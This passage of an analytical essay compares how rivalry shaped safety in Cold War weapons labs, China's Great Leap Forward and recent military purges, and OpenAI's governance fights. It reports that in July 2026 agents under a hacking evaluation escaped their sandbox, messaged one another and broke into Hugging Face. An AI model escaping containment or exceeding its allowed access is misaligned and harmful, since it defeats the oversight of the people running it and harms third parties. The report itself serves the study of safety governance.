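A rival's criticism can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead, judged it unsafe and advised against building it. An article in Washington Monthly calls this conclusion mistaken and says that Los Alamos took it as an insult. Yet the article also quotes Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, saying that people at Los Alamos were his best source on the faults of a large laser project at Livermore. Outsiders can learn a great deal from rivals if someone else can check the rivals' claims.

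### Thor, Jupiter and the case for competition

The armed services competed as well. The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter were intermediate-range missiles that did nearly the same job and carried the same warhead, the W49. In 1956 the defense secretary gave the Air Force responsibility for operating land-based missiles of this range, but the Army kept developing Jupiter. After Sputnik the government put both missiles into production because that was easier than choosing between them. Brezhnev funded two competing weapons for the same reason a decade later.

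Harvey Sapolsky, the political scientist who supervised Francis's thesis, defends this kind of competition. He argues that civilian leaders learn more when services compete, because each service has a reason to expose the weaknesses in another's plans. A service that might lose a mission also has a reason to invent something better. Polaris is good evidence for the claim about invention. If the Army had controlled all missile development, the Navy might have spent years adapting submarines to Jupiter. The Navy also had to defend its independence later, when the Air Force's Strategic Air Command proposed in 1960 a single command for all strategic nuclear weapons, including Polaris. The Naval Submarine League describes how the Navy resisted.

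The claim about information is weaker, because rivals can share interests. Livermore and Los Alamos both wanted nuclear testing to continue, so Congress could not expect either to argue for a ban. In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore's director to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, study whether problems in the stockpile required nuclear tests. The director agreed, but also announced a separate report by Miller, who ran Livermore's defence programmes. Miller and colleagues concluded that inspection and non-nuclear tests could not keep the stockpile reliable in the long term. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) later reported major successes in finding and resolving stockpile problems without nuclear tests, which is strong evidence against that conclusion.

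Competition also mostly stopped once the government had assigned a warhead to a laboratory. The informal rule against duplication saved money, but it meant that no other laboratory was developing a Polaris warhead in case Livermore's failed.

The harm stayed limited mainly because a laboratory could admit a fault and survive, and because people other than the designers kept looking for faults after delivery. The outcome also depended on what officials rewarded when they chose between designs. In 1956 they backed the bolder promise. In 2007, choosing between the same two laboratories, they picked Livermore over Los Alamos for a warhead that was to enter the stockpile without a nuclear test. Hafemeister reports in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty?* that Los Alamos had offered the more creative design and Livermore a more cautious one that it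 had already tested.

But some known faults lasted for years because correcting them was slow and expensive. In 1972 Sandia developed an electrical system to stop a warhead from arming itself in a fire or a crash. Two years later Sandia questioned the safety of older weapons on aircraft that were ready to take off at short notice. The new system began to enter the stockpile in 1977, but more than a decade later only about half of American nuclear weapons had it.

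## The Chinese Communist Party: the Great Leap Forward and recent military purges

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign from 1958 to 1960 to turn China from a farming country into an industrial power, brought a famine that killed between sixteen and thirty million people. Officials who reported harvests honestly risked losing their jobs, unlike weapons designers at Los Alamos or Livermore, who could report faults and keep theirs. Provincial leaders competed for Mao's approval by exaggerating their harvests, and the state then collected grain based on those claims.

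Since 2023 the party's current leader, Xi Jinping, has removed most of China's top generals and many arms executives. Purges seem to have made officials hurry during the Great Leap Forward but hesitate in the recent case.

### Promotion and punishment in 1958

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a 2016 draft paper by the economists Fan, Xiong and Zhou, describes how the incentives formed. In 1956 Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, resisted Mao's wish for faster industrialisation. The following year Nikita Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States within fifteen years, and Mao replied that China would overtake Britain in the same time. At party conferences in 1958, Mao attacked Zhou and Chen as conservatives until both confessed their mistakes. Several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, including Pan Fusheng in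 Henan, a farming province in central China. Ke Qingshi, who had strongly supported Mao, rose to the Politburo.

Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete over growth, but he had no independent way to check what they told him. The state had closed the private grain markets, so he could not detect a shortage from rising prices. Newspapers were celebrating the campaign. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own and relied on bureaus that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever figures pleased their leaders and to keep the real ones to themselves, in case Beijing asked for them later.

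Xue's advice is good evidence of an internal race, because it kept the true figures from the country's own leaders.

### Competing harvest claims

On 8 June 1958, officials at a commune (a large collective farm) in Henan claimed a record wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, about 15 tons per hectare. The country's real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tons per hectare, according to Fan and colleagues' figures. Other places soon announced bigger harvests, which people called sputniks after the Soviet satellite.

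| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Claimed yield, tons per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 15 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 32 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 38 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 24 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 451 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 64 |

These claims were about single plots or farms, but the exaggeration spread to the totals that provinces sent to Beijing. All twenty-two provinces in Fan and colleagues' data overstated their 1958 harvest. Shandong reported about four times what it had grown, and Sichuan, the most populous province, reported double its actual harvest. Even Jilin, which exaggerated the least, overstated its harvest by 13%. Jilin's strength was heavy industry, so it probably had less to gain from claiming a record grain harvest.

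Mao and his colleagues knew that some of the harvest reports were false. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration when he estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million. In one economic model of subordinates who tell a superior what he wants to hear, the superior recognizes the distortion and, on average, corrects for it. Tan tried to do the same, but without reliable figures he couldn't judge how large the correction should be.

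Mao was also too hopeful to want a large correction. Fan and colleagues think he tolerated the contest partly because he believed it raised morale. As the arbiter, he could have ended it by punishing a few people for false claims, but he instead punished those who doubted them.

### From the reported harvest to the food left

Planners in Beijing used projected harvests to set procurement quotas, the amounts of grain each province had to hand over to the state. They also considered industry's needs and how easily trains and boats could carry the grain, so a false report did not change a quota by a fixed formula. But inflated reports were still dangerous. If the state had asked for a quarter of every reported harvest, it would have taken 28% of the real harvest in Jilin, half of it in Sichuan and slightly more than all of it in Shandong.

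The false figures reduced the next harvest too. Mao and other leaders worried about what to do with the supposed grain surplus, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people also left farm work between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. In the communes, a family that worked harder did not eat more, so people had less reason to work hard.

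Grain output fell by 15% in 1959, but state procurement rose. Fan and colleagues put the increase at 10% in one passage and 14.5% in another. Suppose a district harvested 100 tons in 1958, gave the state 25 and kept 75. If it followed the national pattern in 1959, it would have harvested 85 tons and given up about 28, leaving 57, almost a quarter less than the year before.

Provincial officials sold some of the collected grain back to hungry villages, which eased the loss in some places but not in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, the province where the wheat contest had begun. Officials there pursued excessive quotas and persecuted peasants who resisted. When people began to starve, local leaders tried to conceal it and stopped refugees from leaving. At least a million people died in Xinyang between October 1959 and April 1960. Mao did not hear about it until 24 October 1960.

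Fan and colleagues estimate about 4 million excess deaths nationwide in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. In those two years China exported almost 7 million tons of grain, and in 1960 its granaries still held 16.5 million tons.

### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues argue that Mao did not know how bad the famine was, though some historians think he knew and accepted the deaths for the sake of the campaign. Fan and colleagues test their argument by comparing decisions made by different officials. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages. By 1959, provincial officials were selling back more in places where the famine was worse, so they evidently knew about it. Beijing did not systematically take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

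The procurement system had adapted to earlier disasters, so rigid rules may not explain Beijing's behaviour. After the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the government cut procurement in Hubei from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent the province 0.45 million tons from elsewhere.

The test is stronger evidence that Beijing did not act on the famine than that it did not know about it, because a government may knowingly keep taking grain from a hungry province if it values exports and factories more. Fan and colleagues also mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find solutions themselves and, some months later, received word that they had, although the hunger had grown worse. Leaders in Beijing therefore had some warning and accepted reassurance too easily. An official told to handle a shortage himself also had little reason to report it again.

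### Rank and procurement

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure how much ambition contributed to the famine. They compared provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members, one rank below. The Politburo ranked above both and had about twenty members. According to a summary of the argument in Farley's *Displays of Loyalty…* (2011), most of them were founders of the party or veterans of its guerrilla wars, and it was very difficult for anyone else to join. A full member therefore had little left to gain, whereas an alternate could hope for promotion to full member, which brought much more status and power.

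Kung and Chen measured radicalism by excess procurement, the grain a province handed over beyond what was reasonable for its harvest. The excess procurement ratio was about 3 percentage points higher under alternate members than under full members. They linked this difference to about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people, or some 44,000 deaths in a province of 40 million. They estimated that political rank alone explained almost 17% of the excess death rate.

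The finding is now in serious doubt. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao examined it critically in the *Journal of Contemporary China* in 2014. In 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the original study, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, issued an expression of concern about it. The editors wrote that errors, including inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating indicators, might make the core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen told them that the original data are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the original analysis.

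*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) is the closest thing to a reply, and it tests the idea by another method. It compares leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, assuming they were otherwise much alike. The gap in procurement between these two groups was three times the average gap between full and alternate members. Kung suggests that this may be why Mao, shortly before the Leap, gave exceptional promotions to some radicals who ranked low among the full members. Their rise would show less eager full members that enthusiasm could earn them promotion.

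Kung's result supports the original argument, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so a comparison near one threshold depends on very few leaders. The 3-point figure is too doubtful to rely on. The broader claim that officials exaggerated to please Mao doesn't depend on that figure, since every province in Fan and colleagues' data exaggerated. This also suggests that leaders of both ranks felt the pressure.

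### The Lushan conference

In July and August 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, where they began by discussing how to correct some of the Leap's mistakes. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the campaign's extremes and the false reports of high yields. Those reports were hiding a famine, which the letter did not mention. Mao took the letter as an attack, and Peng lost his post.

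Peng was a senior official, he wrote to the one person who could change the policy, and he criticised only the policy and its figures. If he could lose his post for that, a county secretary could expect no better. Fan and colleagues write that Peng's fate frightened local officials into reporting high output as the harvest fell, and into hiding the deaths. The party stopped discussing corrections, and the campaign sped up again. Over 1959 and 1960 the party moved more than 23 million additional rural workers to the cities.

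The 1959 harvest would have been poor even without Peng's dismissal, because the party had already cut grain planting that year. But the state collected the autumn grain after Lushan, and most of the deaths came after that. In the spring of 1959, officials had feared looking less enthusiastic than their neighbours. After August, an official who admitted to reporting a false figure also risked being linked to a disgraced enemy of Mao.

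A few officials began to report modest declines in 1960, and Beijing lowered its procurement but sent no relief. The leaders finally got correct information by going around the hierarchy. Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they found. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and discovered how false the reports had been. The government then imported grain, lowered quotas and sent workers back to the fields.

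### Britain, the Soviet Union and the Leap

Competition with other countries explains part of the haste. Mao wanted to overtake Britain and answer Khrushchev's boast, and China exported grain to pay for imports. But the officials who invented harvest figures, as in Hubei, were competing with other provinces. Their false figures weakened China against its foreign rivals because they led the country to move labour and land out of farming.

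Officials who lost this contest mostly lost their posts or their standing. A provincial leader who fell behind did not expect to be shot, as he might have under Stalin. Enmity was therefore probably well below its maximum, yet the race was one of the deadliest in history. In the 2013 race model a disaster harms every team, but in China peasants starved while the officials who had caused the famine usually still had food. People can take terrible risks even if they do not hate losing very much, when others will suffer the consequences.

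### The military purges since 2023

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission had seven members in 2022, but by November 2026 only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained. Zhang's previous job had been to enforce discipline. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026.

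| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Li Yuchao loses command of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles; Li Shangfu, the defence minister, disappears from public view |
| June 2024 | The party expels Li Shangfu |
| October 2025 | The party expels nine officers, including He Weidong and Miao Hua of the commission, and Wang Houbin, the Rocket Force's new commander |
| January 2026 | Investigators open cases against Zhang Youxia, the top-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff |
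| May 2026 | Li Shangfu and another former defence minister, Wei Fenghe, receive suspended death sentences for graft |
| August 2026 | The national legislature removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the commission |
| October 2026 | The party's Central Committee confirms 33 expulsions |

AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported the August removals, citing the state news agency. They came seven months after the investigations began. The Rocket Force has lost two commanders in just over two years, and no successor has appeared in public, according to an analyst quoted in Singh's *How Xi Jinping’s sweeping military purge echoed at a top Chinese leaders’ meeting*. Another analyst told Singh that Xi had purged over 55% of officers ranked full general or above.

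The purge also reached arms manufacturers. According to *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a Japanese analysis reposted on Head Topics, 34 people lost their Central Committee seats in October 2026, though one kept his party membership. Sixteen of the 34 were military officers, and eight had come from state arms manufacturers.

Outsiders disagree about why Xi has done this. In his first years in power, some Western analysts thought he was using an anti-corruption campaign to remove rivals. That explanation fits the later removals less well, because many of those removed owed their careers to him. Two of those expelled in October had served as his military aides, and one had worked for him since the 2000s. The military's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of damaging Xi's authority as well as hurting combat effectiveness, so the official case against them was partly about loyalty. Rival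 officers may have denounced one another to investigators, as Soviet engineers did, but the removals alone cannot show that.

### Corruption and concealed defects

The verdicts are the best-established facts. Wei and Li received death sentences that will become life imprisonment after two years, and an earlier vice-chairman of the commission, Guo Boxiong, is serving a life sentence for corruption. But Chinese courts answer to the party, so their verdicts are weaker evidence of what happened than those of independent courts. The verdicts also don't show whether bribery led the military to buy faulty weapons or only overpriced ones.

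Claims about faulty weapons come mainly from intelligence. In January 2024, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with American intelligence assessments who said that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that missile silo lids in western China did not work properly. Outsiders cannot examine the assessments, and American agencies may have misread the evidence.

If the claims are true, officers hid serious defects from their superiors. An internal race produces this kind of secrecy, but theft can too. A supplier who has stolen the money for fuel hides the empty tank whether or not he has a competitor. To call it race dynamics, we would need evidence that someone cut corners to beat another officer or company to a promotion or an order, and the allegations include none.

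### Falling revenue and delayed contracts

The evidence on procurement is firmer. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, by Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the eight Chinese companies on its list earned $88.3 billion from arms in 2024, 10% less than in 2023 after adjusting for inflation. The total for all 100 companies rose by 5.9%. Six of the eight Chinese companies earned less, as allegations of corruption delayed new purchases and led to reviews of existing contracts.

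NORINCO, the main maker of land weapons, lost 31% of its arms revenue. Aircraft deliveries slowed at AVIC, the largest Chinese arms company, though its revenue fell by only 1.3%. *China’s military firms struggle as corruption purge bites, report says*, a Reuters report carried by Arab News, links the reviews and project delays at NORINCO and at CASC, a state missile and space company, to the removal of their leaders.

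The Wire China (2026) cites SIPRI's estimate that Chinese defence spending rose from $258 billion in 2020 to $314 billion in 2024, so a shortage of money did not cause the decline. It also notes that Chinese arms exports in 2024 were lower than in any year since 2009 except 2020, so weak sales abroad may explain part of the decline, especially at a company that exports heavily.

Lower revenue also doesn't necessarily mean fewer weapons. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, which attributes falling revenue at four of China's seven large state arms groups to both the purges and the army forcing prices down. If corrupt officials used to overpay, an honest buyer would get the same missile for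 less, and the company's revenue would fall even without any delay. The postponed and cancelled contracts are therefore better evidence of a slowdown than the revenue figures.

The SIPRI figures also stop at 2024, before the expulsions of October 2025 and the case against Zhang Youxia. SIPRI plans to publish its next set on 7 December 2026.

### Why one purge hurried officials and the other slowed them

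Mao punished caution, so in 1958 the safe course for a provincial leader was to claim a slightly bigger harvest than his neighbour, much as Soviet police chiefs had asked for larger arrest quotas. Xi's investigators have punished people over money and loyalty, often in connection with weapons purchases, so the safest course for a procurement official is probably to put off signing anything. Investigators can find his signature on an arms contract years later, whereas a false harvest figure was easy to announce and hard to trace afterwards.

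Losing a power struggle was far more dangerous for a Chinese defence minister in 2026 than for most provincial leaders in 1958, but the recent purges seem to have produced less haste than the Great Leap Forward. One reason may be that generals fear investigation more than they fear a rival, and acting exposes them to investigation at least as much as waiting does.

This is still partly guesswork, because fear is only one possible cause of the delays. An official review stops a project whether or not anyone is afraid. Empty posts also slow work down. According to Head Topics, deputies are filling in for the chief of the Joint Staff and the director of political work, who handles senior military appointments. The director's post has had no permanent holder since November 2024. Better evidence of fear would be officials postponing decisions that no review or vacancy was holding up.

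Rivalry with the United States cannot easily explain the slowdown, since it gives China a reason to buy weapons faster. Some of the delay may be useful, because a review can catch a bad contract or a useless part, and people in a hurry skip such checks. But delay doesn't make officials more honest about failures. An officer who expects to be investigated has as much reason to hide a failed missile test as a county secretary had to hide a failed harvest during the Great Leap Forward.

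New weapons have continued to appear. In the newsletter PLA Watch, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) describe newly revealed long-range unmanned aircraft and the equipment that Chinese state companies brought to arms shows in February 2026. The same issue covers the expulsion of senior defence-industry officials from the national legislature. Unmanned aircraft are among the most likely places for China to use military AI, so the purges have evidently not stopped all development there. But we can learn little from an aircraft on display about how much it can do without a human operator, or whether its makers tested the software properly.

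Officials also still compete for Xi's favour. Asia Society's *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance and Party Loyalty?* explains that few younger officials can build personal ties with him, so they compete to show loyalty through their connections to the people around him. It predicts intense factional competition below Xi through 2028. The next party congress is due in autumn 2027, and officials who hope for promotion there have reason to produce something Xi will notice, even while colleagues in procurement have good reason to do as little as possible.

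## OpenAI: internal conflict and safety checks, 2023–2026

OpenAI has strong competitors, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It also depends on investors and answers to courts and regulators, so it is not an example of concentrated AI power. Its 2023 leadership struggle can show how rivalry inside an AI developer affects safety work. Because OpenAI was under market pressure throughout, the struggle cannot show whether a project without competitors would behave the same way.

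The evidence is unusually good because people from both sides testified under oath in a lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 for betraying its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in California in spring 2026. But Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected the claims after two hours because Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so it did not decide who was telling the truth.

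### November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. When it added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to humanity rather than shareholders, as Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* explains. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

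Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, transcribed by a forum user as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to them by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

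Alliances could shift quickly. In October 2023, after Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever supported the idea at one point, but a month later he voted with her against Altman.

The board made Murati temporary chief executive, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Obsolete reports that the employees' chance to sell billions of dollars in shares also depended on the outcome. Sutskever himself signed a letter for Altman's return. He told the court he did so to keep the company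 from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would run OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Directors who cared mainly about beating Anthropic would not have considered a merger, so competition between the companies poorly explains the board's side of the quarrel.

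Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. He was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown in trust but no conduct that required Altman's removal.

### What the losers lost

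The two sides were competing over who would lead the company if it built AGI. In 2023, Murati told staff that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever said Altman should not have his finger on the button, according to reporting collected in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025).

The losers, however, did well by the standards of earlier cases. They and Altman were enemies, but none of them had to fear prison or poverty. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, but he kept a financial interest that has since grown in value, and he founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Murati later left and now runs Thinking Machines Lab.

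The quarrels inside OpenAI added to the external race because the losers could leave and compete. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after losing a contest for control of OpenAI. A merger of all the leading developers would prevent some new competitors from forming this way, but it would also make losing an internal dispute much worse, since a defeated researcher would have nowhere else to do the work.

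The board, as arbiter, had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last because the staff were free to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. In a single project with no outside employer, a board might find it easier to remove a leader, though a leader who controlled the board could also find it easier to remove critics.

### Releases and the safety board

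Murati testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo and the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman had falsely claimed legal approval for a release without safety testing.

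These accounts are less independent than they look, because Sutskever got his information and screenshots from Murati, and the newspaper's story concerned the same kind of evidence, which OpenAI executives had collected. Sutskever never asked Kwon about the matter. He admitted under oath that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is decent evidence that Altman told her something untrue, but it does not establish that the model skipped its review. Altman told the court that he considers himself honest and disagreed with witnesses who said otherwise.

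A clearer example of a missed review is Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, which it ran in its Bing search engine. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then acknowledged to the New York Times in 2024 that it had used an early version without the safety board's prior review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman.

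Market pressure explains the haste in both episodes better than internal rivalry does. Microsoft wanted a better search engine and had no part in the quarrels among OpenAI's executives. The haste also seems to have outlasted those quarrels. By April 2025, when Sutskever, Murati and most of Altman's other critics had left, Obsolete cited reports that OpenAI had sharply cut safety testing time and had released powerful models without the safety reports it had promised. But market pressure doesn't fully explain a false statement to a colleague. If the executives had agreed that the company had to hurry, they could have skipped the review openly. Someone who expected a colleague to object had a reason to mislead her.

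### What the board knew

Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, not over any single event. She had been more specific in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show, where she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

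Toner was a first-hand witness to what the board was told, but she was also on the losing side. Taylor, the new chairman, replied that WilmerHale's review had found that the old board's decision was not driven by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding counters the claim that the directors fired Altman over a dangerous product, but it does not contradict Toner's account of what he left out. Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted the misunderstandings. There is good evidence that the directors lacked information they thought they needed, but much weaker evidence that Altman withheld it on purpose.

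Competition with other companies might explain keeping a product from a board that could delay it, but it is not a convincing reason to keep the ownership of an investment fund from the board. A struggle over who controlled the company is a better explanation, particularly as Altman's opponents were secretive too. They accused him of evading checks but skipped some obvious ones themselves. Sutskever hid his memo from two of his fellow directors, Altman and Brockman, so neither could correct it before the vote. Of the witnesses he named in it, he spoke only to Murati. He later said that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

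Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati also complained that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. If he did this deliberately, it was a mild form of counterbalancing. But according to TechCrunch, staff complained that he avoided conflict, and a manager who hates to disappoint anyone can cause the same confusion without planning to. Brezhnev's reluctance to choose between missile designers had similar effects on a larger scale.

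### Superalignment's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never got close to that much. Its budget came from the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

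The sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled for computing power, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The team's shortage of chips is probably the best-supported allegation. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it never defined the promise. The company could have spread the 20% evenly over four years, at 5% a year, or left most of it until the end. The figure covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its supply doubled, the promised amount would have been 10% of the total. OpenAI did at least abandon the arrangement for keeping the promise when it dissolved the team after ten months.

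Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to rise to match each new model. They favoured rigorous tests of models under development over more theoretical work on future ones. This was a legitimate disagreement about research, but it does not explain why the company had announced such a large commitment less than a year earlier.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. Competition can explain the early shortage, because it made chips scarce and gave managers a reason to prefer products. Sutskever's defeat better explains the change after November, since a safety team may lose its budget simply because its patron has lost a fight about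 something else. Revenge is an unlikely motive, because Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, was among the executives who decided on the team's requests.

Outsiders heard little about this until people resigned. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never used it and would change the paperwork.

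### The Safety and Security Committee

In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, a board panel that can stop the release of a model. Its chairman is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Altman sat on the committee at first, and outsiders saw his stepping down as making it more independent.

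The committee gained importance in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose beyond profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, including that the company's directors consider only its mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests, when deciding matters of safety and security. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and may require precautions, including halting a release. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend the company's board meetings and see its information on safety decisions.

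At the trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. Even Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging. It also notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has real authority, or that it asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

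The report expresses doubt that the committee can supervise a company of this size. The committee's four members work part-time, and the report found no public evidence that they have staff. Every other member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board in September 2026, though the agreements required one more independent director by late October. Two directors who had joined that summer ran companies that were important OpenAI customers.

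### Missed warnings and a partial pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. One team had noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages, but had not understood what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company repaired the fault and resumed the tests three days later.

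Not For Private Gain does not suggest that one faction hid these warnings from another. Haste and poor communication are enough to explain the failure. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. A panel that mainly reviews models before release can easily miss a danger that arises during training or testing, just as a check on delivery would have missed the corrosion in the Polaris warheads.

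On 18 August, about a month after the attack, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and take steps to slow its training of models. It cited the attack and a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, a level at which OpenAI's own safety framework calls for halting further development. It paused some of Astra's training and testing. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra "soon".

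The pause is some evidence that a safety check can slow a company under commercial pressure, but it was partial and short. It also came soon after a public disaster, when a second escape would have been extremely damaging, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for caution. The company had planned to add safeguards for critical models to its framework before any model reached that level. It had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it had to choose its precautions for Astra as it went along. The pause is also a weak test of the committee, which matters most when executives want to release a model and the committee does not. If the executives supported the pause, it does not show who would win such a dispute.

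## The White House in 2026: factions competing over AI policy

Senior officials in Washington spent much of 2026 fighting over how closely the government should check AI companies, whereas OpenAI's executives had fought over one such company. The officials were competing for authority and for influence with President Donald Trump, and none of them was trying to build AI first. They were not a controlling group in the strict sense, because courts, Congress and voters could overrule them. Trump could settle the dispute among them, but he repeatedly left it open.

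Most of what outsiders know about private calls and motives comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have belonged to the camps they described. The White House denies that there is a split, and a spokesperson called one account of it "fake news" (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). The orders, public statements and deadlines are better documented.

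### The camps

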